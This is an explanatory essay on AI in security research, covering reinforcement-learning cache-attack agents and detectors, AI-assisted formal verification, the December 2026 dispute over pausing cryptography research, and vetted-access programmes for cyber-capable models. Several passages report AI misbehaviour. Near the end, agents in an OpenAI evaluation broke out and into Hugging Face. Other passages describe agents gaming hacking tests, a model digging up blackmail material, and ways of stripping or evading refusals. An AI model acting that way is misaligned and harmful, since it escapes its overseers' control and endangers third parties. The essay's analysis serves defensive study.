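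| MACTA | 97.8% | 99.9% | 31.2% | 1.1% |

MACTA's 97.8% on the textbook attack is striking because the attack was absent from its training and simple turn-taking reached only 0.9%. But the result does not show how the detector would cope with a new category of attack. The attacker and victim shared no memory and the attacker could not flush the cache, so prime+probe was the only category that Luo and colleagues had expected to work on a cache of this type. The detector had therefore probably learned to recognise that category and then met a new sequence from it.

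The team also froze the final MACTA detector and trained a new attacker against it from scratch. The attacker took longer to learn, but it still guessed about four secrets per round, compared with about five without a detector. The paper reports this as a roughly 20% cut in bandwidth.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than the table suggests, because the 1.1% rate is for rounds of only 64 memory accesses. Harmless programs would therefore set off an alarm roughly once every 6,000 accesses, which a modern processor gets through in well under a millisecond. Most of the false alarms came from short stretches of harmless activity that happened to look like prime+probe. The detector might raise fewer of them if it watched for longer before deciding, but it already took 12 steps on average to stop AutoCAT's attackers, which needed only about 12 steps for each secret.

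All of these detection results date from 2023 and come from one small simulated cache. Installing the detector in a real processor would require hardware changes. The detector also became slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks as training continued, apparently because it was forgetting some old ones.

No other group seems to have published a retest of the detector. Nakanishi and Akiyama discuss MACTA in their 2025 paper but do not test it, and they misreport one of its results. They write that its attackers evade the detector trained alongside them more than 99% of the time, but that figure is for Cyclone, which the attackers had not trained against. The attackers escaped MACTA's own detectors in about 69% of rounds. MACTA is good evidence that varied opponents make a better detector, but it does not yet show that the detector would be useful in practice.

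### When a search finds nothing

The main technical objection is that a failed search does not prove a design secure. Luo and colleagues accept this and claim only that AutoCAT measures a defence's robustness better than testing with known attacks does.

Fu and colleagues ran into this problem with InvisiSpec, one of the four defences. After repairing an error in it, they searched again for 52 minutes and found nothing, even when they made the simulated cache smaller. Then they also shrank a component that tracks unfinished memory requests, so that programs had to compete for it, and a new leak appeared within a 26-minute run. This leak was a fundamental flaw that called for a redesign. Anyone who had stopped after the first rerun could easily have thought the repaired defence was secure.

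A formal proof can cover every program and every input at once, so it can give an assurance that no amount of searching can. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that the timing of a small processor depends, clock cycle by clock cycle, only on the information its leakage contract exposes. If a program keeps its secrets out of that information, an attacker cannot learn them from this timing, even with a method that nobody has thought of yet.

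The guarantee applies only to a processor that has a reduced set of instructions and runs one thread at a time, and it doesn't cover power consumption or attacks that need physical access. Industrial processors are far more complex, and Geier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving such contracts for them still took too many resources to be practical.

Proofs about software have also taken a lot of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the work of writing proofs by hand.

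AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to help verify a 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time spent building the framework. A program checks the proof's roughly 1.6 million lines, so nobody has to read them. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The researchers still had to design the overall approach and write instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as the paper. Their theorem does not yet guarantee that one process cannot leak data to another, which is the property that matters most for side channels.

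Agents still do worse on some large projects. In *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to restore parts removed from existing proofs, the agents rebuilt all or most of the proofs for three small projects but only part of those for larger ones.

A proof can also establish the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software with roughly 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand, though this estimate rests mainly on one comparison. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the correct order, and the error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with independent software. Philipp also notes that a proof of correct results cannot detect timing leaks, so he had to test for them separately.

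Proof is therefore the better choice for a small, critical component if its design is available and someone can state exactly what it must not leak. Search is more useful for a finished commercial chip, an early prototype, or a design whose specification may be wrong. The argument that proof takes too much work is getting weaker, at least for software. Search may eventually matter most for checking the assumptions behind proofs.

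### Why the builders publish their tools

The teams behind AutoCAT, MACTA and AMuLeT all released their code. Fu and colleagues wanted other architects to be able to test new defences as they design them. They also reported the flaws they found in existing defences to the people who designed them.

MACTA acknowledges that someone could use its attacker to develop malicious attacks, but argues that researchers have to explore attacks to build secure systems, that its program covers only the cache part of a real attack, and that the work produced a stronger detector. The last point is weaker than it sounds because the detector exists only in simulation, whereas the team ran sequences from a MACTA attacker on two commercial Intel processors, where at least 99.97% of the guesses were right. Those tests relied on CacheQuery, as AutoCAT's had, so they were still some way from a practical attack.

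The better argument for publication is that it lets other people check and improve the work. Nakanishi and Akiyama ran the released AutoCAT code, measured how many of the agent's actions were useless, and built a version that often trains faster. Fu and colleagues found the undocumented optimisation in SpecLFB because its code was public, and Kosasih could test two detectors because they were publicly available.

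A controlled programme for approved researchers could provide some of this checking without giving the tools to everyone, but its organisers would have to guess in advance who will do useful work. Nakanishi and Akiyama, of Ritsumeikan University in Japan, had not been part of the original team. Because the code was public, they could start without anyone's approval.

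## The case for holding back attack-finding research

An attacker would not have needed approval either. The code that Nakanishi and Akiyama improved is just as available to someone who wants to steal a key, and its developers cannot take it back. Some people conclude that such research should go more slowly. Others would let it continue but keep the results private. Slowing the research means fewer secret findings that could leak, but it can also delay repairs, because a flaw must be found before anyone can fix it.

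The case for holding back this research depends on claims about the tools, the skill of attackers, the economics of attack and the time needed to replace a broken system. Most are factual claims, and some have better evidence than others.

### The same search for anyone

By design, AutoCAT receives the same reward for guessing a secret whether a chip designer or an attacker is using it. A language model can refuse requests, so how much it helps attackers depends on how well its developer can tell them from defenders, which has to be tested. The two often ask for the same thing, because a defender also wants a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

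Until recently, a lack of skill stopped most would-be attackers. The claim that AI removes this barrier can also be tested, and for ordinary software the evidence is fairly strong. Anthropic engineers with no security training used AI to get a working exploit overnight. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) attributes this to AI making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible.

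The evidence is weaker for processors, because AutoCAT needed specialists to set up the search and interpret the output. But an attacker needs only one sequence that works on one target, and does not need to know why it works or whether someone has already published it. The analysis that slows defenders may therefore hardly delay attackers, though they would still have to do the practical work that AutoCAT left to people.

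### Rare successes

Attackers can also succeed even when most of their attempts fail. Suppose each organisation's defences stop an attack 99% of the time, independently of the others. A criminal who tries the attack on 500 organisations, and does not mind which one they get into, has a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99^500).

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may help attackers more than defenders even when both have the same tools, because an attacker whose exploit fails can try again, while a defender who misses one attack may suffer serious damage. Defenders also have to test each fix and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can therefore make use of unreliable tools earlier than defenders can. Most of the experts they surveyed expected AI to keep favouring attackers, though by a shrinking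 margin.

The team also found that AI agents were poor at planning complex security work, which they thought hampered defence in particular. That finding soon became dated, as by early 2026 agents were confirming flaws in Firefox by running their own tests. The argument about repairs has held up better, because more capable models do not make hospitals install updates any sooner.

But the arithmetic sometimes favours the defender. If an attacker has to get past three independent barriers, each of which fails one time in ten, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Anthropic's first Firefox exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some barriers of this kind. A single repair to a popular program also protects everyone who installs it. The August letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) refers to a "defenders'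 window" for fixing weaknesses that have built up over years. If a program contains few enough flaws, defenders who search first could leave attackers with little to find. So whether a defender must cover everything is partly an empirical question too, and the answer probably varies a lot between systems.

The economics of attack are changing as well. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models would make it profitable to tailor attacks to individual victims. (The first author also led the later Anthropic work on Firefox exploits.) In simplified form, an attack pays if

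v × n > c

where v is the profit per victim, n is the number of victims and c is the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. When c is high, attackers concentrate on software with millions of users and treat every victim alike. Language models lower c, so that programs with only a few thousand users become worth attacking. They can also raise v, because a model can read what the attacker has stolen and adapt the ransom demand. In one test, a model searched the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron without human help and found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could have used.

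An attacker who makes $10 per victim needs more than 10,000 victims to profit from a $100,000 exploit, but just over 200 to profit from a $2,000 one. Anthropic's first two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each, though an exploit that worked against the fully protected browser would have cost more.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely. Evidence has since supported both parts of their prediction. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to set ransom demands based on the victims' financial records. The jump from two to 181 working Firefox exploits suggests that the cost of finding and exploiting flaws has also fallen sharply.

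The 2025 paper's prediction that models would find many easy flaws in minor software was, if anything, too cautious. Within a year, models were finding flaws in some of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Minor software may still be the bigger problem, because a program with a few thousand users may have one volunteer maintainer or none, whereas Mozilla had engineers ready to deal with 112 reports.

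### Systems that take years to replace

Project Zero's 90-day deadline suits software that its maker can update over the internet much better than it suits processors. Software changes can block some leaks in a chip already in use, but a published attack that exploits any other leak keeps working until the owner replaces the machine.

Cryptographic standards are also slow to replace, in their case because the same algorithms are built into browsers, servers and many other devices, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Organisations had already begun to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they now planned to complete their own move in the first half of 2027 rather than in several years' time, with critical systems finishing earlier. Most organisations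 lack these companies' money and inside knowledge of the problem, and will probably take longer.

Even a prompt upgrade to stronger encryption cannot protect data that someone has already copied. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they had the means. If a thief copied an encrypted medical record in 2025 and a method for reading it appears in 2030, the thief can read it even if the hospital upgraded its encryption in 2027.

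The best argument for withholding a method is that no disclosure deadline is long enough to protect a record that has already been copied. This is a weaker argument against searching for methods, because the record is just as exposed if the thief finds one independently.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

These arguments began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two of its model's findings and noted that neither affected any system in use. Later findings were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography the internet depends on. Both had promptly told the US government and kept the details private.

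On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the talks began in the summer, and that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

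It is not certain which companies stopped. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

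The Reuters sources also described rules the NSA had proposed for future work. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Clearances are common in government contracting but have rarely restricted theoretical science. Requiring them for cryptography research would be the government's strictest control on the field since the 1990s, when it tried to restrict the use and export of many encryption programs and eventually failed.

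The joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. Anthropic and OpenAI defended the testing, saying that they need to know what a model can do before they release it and that early discovery gives defenders time to act. But they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

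In a podcast broadcast the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how it should proceed and who should see the results. This is compatible with the joint statement, since someone can accept the government's authority and still think a pause is a mistake. But his remarks suggest that OpenAI was unlikely to resist a pause.

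In their statement, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it. A lack of known attacks is not enough. Goldwasser welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, since people need time to assess and repair them. But slowing the research is a different matter. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a slowdown would hold back legitimate researchers without stopping their adversaries. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption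 products, which the article discloses.)

The distinction between disclosure and discovery addresses much of the case for a pause, but it doesn't fully address the fear of theft. If an adversary would otherwise take years to find a weakness, a company that finds it first has created something worth stealing. Careful disclosure helps only if the company can keep the secret, and AI companies have had trouble controlling even their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it could have acted sooner to prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

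The timing also favours continuing the research. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms. If a replacement turns out to be weak, people can still change their plans now, whereas after the move they would have to start again. Because replacing a standard is slow, there is reason to withhold a weakness found in an old one, but also reason to search the new ones quickly. Green's view depends on at least some of the replacements withstanding attack.

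### Would others find the same weaknesses?

Much of the disagreement comes down to timing. Suppose that defenders learn of a weakness at time D and need a further time M to replace the affected systems, while attackers can use the weakness from time A. Users are then exposed for

D + M − A

or not at all if this is negative. If a replacement takes three years and attackers would find the weakness in two, defenders who learn of it today leave their users exposed for one year. A pause that delays the defenders' discovery by two months extends this to fourteen months, unless it delays the attackers as well. A pause therefore reduces exposure only if it holds attackers up for longer than it holds defenders up. It could do so if attackers depend heavily on stolen or published work, which is again an empirical question.

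The public evidence on this is thin. One Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese company could take longer than 90 days to make the same discovery, because it would have to choose the right problem and devote enough computing power to it. But every rival now knows from the public warnings that there is something to find. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one specialist tried to infer the nature of the discovery from the NSA's guidance.

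An earlier attempt at secrecy also went badly. In March 2026 Google announced that it had found a way for a future quantum computer to break common encryption, but withheld the method because it thought the risk of misuse was too great. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a result without revealing how it works. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the method stayed secret for only a few days. Outside researchers also found that the first version of the proof could be used to "prove" false claims, and Google had to correct it. The episode is a bad sign for any plan that needs a secret to last for years, though it does not show that rivals would have found the method unaided.

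Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This seems right about the long run, but supporters of a pause could reply that they need only a delay, and that even a year would let many organisations upgrade. A practical objection to the NSA's reported approach is that American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or lose access to key research. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might even be barred from their own work if the government classified it. Such rules would slow some of the people best able to help defenders, without binding attackers abroad.

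### Preparing for a weakness that nobody will name

Withholding results also has a drawback, because users cannot easily prepare for a weakness they don't know about. The NSA tried to avoid this problem by announcing the remedy without the weakness. On 2 December it urged operators of classified government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat, though researchers expected attacks to improve. Organisations could act on this advice without learning anything that would obviously help an attacker.

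Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that communicating responsibly sometimes means waiting. A mathematical advance does not necessarily break the systems built on that mathematics, and an early announcement can cause alarm before anyone knows whether those systems are affected. In November, Anthropic shared a separate set of cryptographic findings privately before publishing them at the end of the month. Outside experts have since judged that those findings do not threaten cryptography in use.

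But withholding the details also caused alarm. The 2 December announcement set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Soghoian notes that the US standards agency, NIST, did not name the affected algorithms, and understands that the experts who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret. Everyone else had to rely on hints from people who might not have inside knowledge. Soghoian worries most that frightened organisations will rush an upgrade that needs careful planning and testing, which would cost more and could take important systems offline.

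Soghoian wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them speak publicly. This would help organisations judge how urgent the problem is and decide which systems to upgrade first. But any explanation detailed enough to settle those questions would also show attackers where to look.

Announcing only the remedy worked as well as it did because NIST had already published a replacement, its post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. The owner of a leaking processor may have no comparable replacement. To reduce the risk, the owner would need to know which programs should not share the chip, and it would be hard to explain that without revealing something about the leak.

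## The case for building the tools but restricting who can use them

Others think attackers will inevitably get AI agents that can find and exploit flaws, so defenders should build such agents first and control who runs them. Some researchers want to keep the agents inside closed test environments. AI companies have instead begun to offer their strongest models to people and organisations they have vetted.

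### Attack agents in a closed environment

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from the argument by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues that AI makes it cheap to tailor attacks to small targets. Its hypothetical attacker wants money and has no state backing.

Zhuo and colleagues find a weakness in each of the ways developers try to stop models from helping attackers. Removing exploits from the training data leaves a model's general ability to reason about code intact. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Filters that check single requests can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch its users and cut them off, but this achieves little once someone leaks or reproduces the model. They conclude that defenders have to learn how AI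 attacks work. Ordinary scanning reveals flaws, but it doesn't predict which of them an attacker would use or in what combination.

They first propose better benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Existing benchmarks cover only parts of an attack. They don't test, for example, whether an agent can chain several exploits or control a machine after a break-in. The team wants to collect real attacks, record the stages of each, and build simulated systems that test an agent on every stage. The simulations would need careful checking, because agents sometimes pass a hacking test by exploiting a mistake in the test.

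The second proposal is to train agents specifically to discover vulnerabilities. Most attack agents at the time were general language models that followed a procedure written by experts and did not learn from experience. Cyber ranges, which are replicas of computer systems for practising attack and defence, would let agents learn by reinforcement, much as AutoCAT did. The reward is easy to define because an exploit either works or fails.

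The paper lists using trained agents to find unknown vulnerabilities as underexplored, but in the same month a general-purpose model found 22 in Firefox. Special training may matter less than the team expected. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that spring, for hacking. Its hacking ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. OpenAI did train a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it beat the general model it was based on at turning known flaws into exploits, but did worse on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well.

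The third proposal, on governance, has held up better over time. An organisation would test each version of an attack agent and assign it to a tier that limits where it can run. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet, with few permissions and logs that nobody could alter unnoticed. Their findings would go to separate agents that only detect, explain and repair flaws, and organisations could release those agents widely.

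This depends on the same kind of access control that Zhuo and colleagues criticise a few pages earlier. The two positions are compatible, since access control can stop defenders from supplying attackers with more AI even if it cannot take AI away from attackers who already have it. But the team concedes that limiting an expert-level agent to responsible users would be even harder than training one, and suggests enforcing the limits through the surrounding computer system as well as through the model's refusals. Attack and defence are also hard to separate cleanly, because the findings passed to the defensive side include tests that check whether a repaired flaw has come back. Such a test often has to trigger the flaw, which makes it close to a proof of concept.

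### Project Glasswing

The companies' version of the idea emerged in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had found thousands of serious ones, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

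Outside testing supported the claim of a large advance. Mosk cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded companies.

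Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly, so it withheld the model from general release to give defenders time to make repairs first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine these on a less capable model. Two months later, it still lacked such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had them.

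The launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

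On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how consistently it applied its standard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

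Choosing members by how much harm an attack on them could do makes sense while access is scarce, but it favours large suppliers over minor programs that may have nobody to fix them. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Deciding who is a defender

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave people more help with security work once they had verified their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer or from someone planning a break-in. Refusing all such requests frustrates legitimate researchers, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well as what they asked for.

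In April OpenAI released a more permissive model to vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them. At the time, Anthropic was selecting organisations by the importance of their software, while OpenAI was verifying whoever applied.

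The two approaches have since become much more alike. In August OpenAI, which now calls its programme Daybreak, divided access into a Blue tier for ordinary defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest. The table compares the two lower Anthropic tiers with OpenAI's two, as of early December 2026.

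| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, advanced vulnerability research |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations and individuals | Organisations |
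| Main checks | Identity or business registration, account security | Also evidence of professional testing work | Identity and purpose; individuals need a physical security key | Stronger verification and access controls |
| Help with security work on the newest general models | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the most detail about the evidence applicants need. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews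 each application for this tier with the US government.

OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI also says that buying its services does not guarantee approval.

The access tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, complied with 1.5% of requests under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. Blue access removes obstacles to everyday defensive tasks, but anyone who needs to write a difficult exploit has to get Red access.

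These checks make users identifiable but don't reveal what an approved person intends to do. Monitoring can then catch some misuse. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data for this purpose, although some organisations have exemptions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse. A thief could also take over an honest user's account, which is presumably why both companies have tightened their sign-in rules.

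Another option is to restrict the model's output instead of its users. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when someone can direct a powerful model freely. Its business customers can use Claude Security to have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This approach is close to the third proposal of Zhuo and colleagues. It suits a company that mainly wants repairs, and it should reach far more people than direct access can. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to understand how an attack works, and a list of unrepaired flaws is still sensitive information.

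### Researchers and countries left out

Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, although businesses rely on them to find flaws and often pay them for each valid report. Both AI companies now accept individuals, but only at the lower tier. OpenAI's current rules do not reduce refusals for individuals approved for Blue when they use its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates from the leading models in August.

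A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but the higher tiers are designed for professional testing teams. Academics like Nakanishi and Akiyama, who improved AutoCAT, could find it hard to supply client references or testing certificates. Willison, an independent software developer, argues that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure software. The argument seems strongest for small open-source projects, whose maintainers and volunteers may have no employer to apply for them.

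Whole countries are also outside the programmes. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in such countries. These rules predate Glasswing, but they kept firms such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky out of it. Mosk found that the large US firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms, and warns of a growing gap in software security between countries. Lenovo has customers around the world, so this gap could also harm people outside the excluded countries.

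The exclusion addresses a serious risk. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the possibility that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and the company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A state that obtained the model this way could use it against the systems Glasswing is meant to protect. Output-only access might be a reasonable compromise for some excluded suppliers, because they could repair widely used products without receiving an attack tool. Anthropic has not proposed this for Chinese or Russian firms.

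### Private firms as gatekeepers

So far, two companies that also sell the models have made most of the decisions about who can use them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets the companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. If approved security firms can find flaws that their competitors cannot, these decisions will also affect which firms survive.

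The commercial conflict is probably sharpest where Anthropic sells its own product. A security firm that wants to build a tool on Anthropic's restricted models needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for tools that let customers direct the model. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so it may be judging applications from competitors. It can also narrow or withdraw a member's access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant who suspected unfair treatment would have little way to check, though none of this shows that Anthropic has treated anyone unfairly.

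Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to do this work. So far, governments have played a narrower role. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, so a foreign power company may need US agreement to test its own grid with these models.

Governments can also intervene much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and a public version with stronger safeguards called Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood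 that officials knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but believed this method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Mythos 5 was available again by August. The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument about gatekeepers, because the government cut off defenders' access at least as arbitrarily as a company could have.

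### An earlier attempt to draw the line by law

Governments had already tried to write rules that separate attack tools from defensive research. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export licence. Its decisions are binding in a member country only once that country puts them into national law. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the group's rules on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013, at the urging of Britain and France, the group added controls related to "intrusion software".

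It defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems used to command and deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on development technology caused most of the trouble for researchers. Hinck writes that it would have covered proofs of concept and programs that generate exploits automatically.

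In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which might have required researchers to get a licence before sending an exploit abroad or even showing it to a foreign colleague. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the language was vague and far too broad, and would directly affect his work. The department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. The United States then asked the other members to narrow the controls and, after a failed attempt in 2016, succeeded in December 2017.

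Members agreed to replace broad wording about software that works with intrusion software with a narrower reference to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. A researcher could now send details of a flaw to a maker in another country without asking a government first. Hinck points out that it remained unclear how the exemptions applied to particular tools. They plainly help someone reporting a flaw they have found, but it is less clear how far they help with a tool for finding undiscovered flaws.

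The US rules took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out a licence exception that allows most exports but tightens the terms for certain governments and countries. The exception does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The restrictions therefore ended up depending on the recipient and the purpose, much as those of the AI companies now do. The rules also exclude software that has already been published, so they would presumably not restrict AutoCAT's released code.

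The exemptions are an achievement because they protect a useful activity without requiring every researcher to prove their good character. But the Wassenaar process was far too slow for AI. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A government that wanted to regulate access would need a faster procedure, preferably one less sudden than the June order.

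### When containment fails

Vetting users also does not control an agent that acts outside its instructions. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the test itself, so better checks on its customers would not have prevented the break-in.

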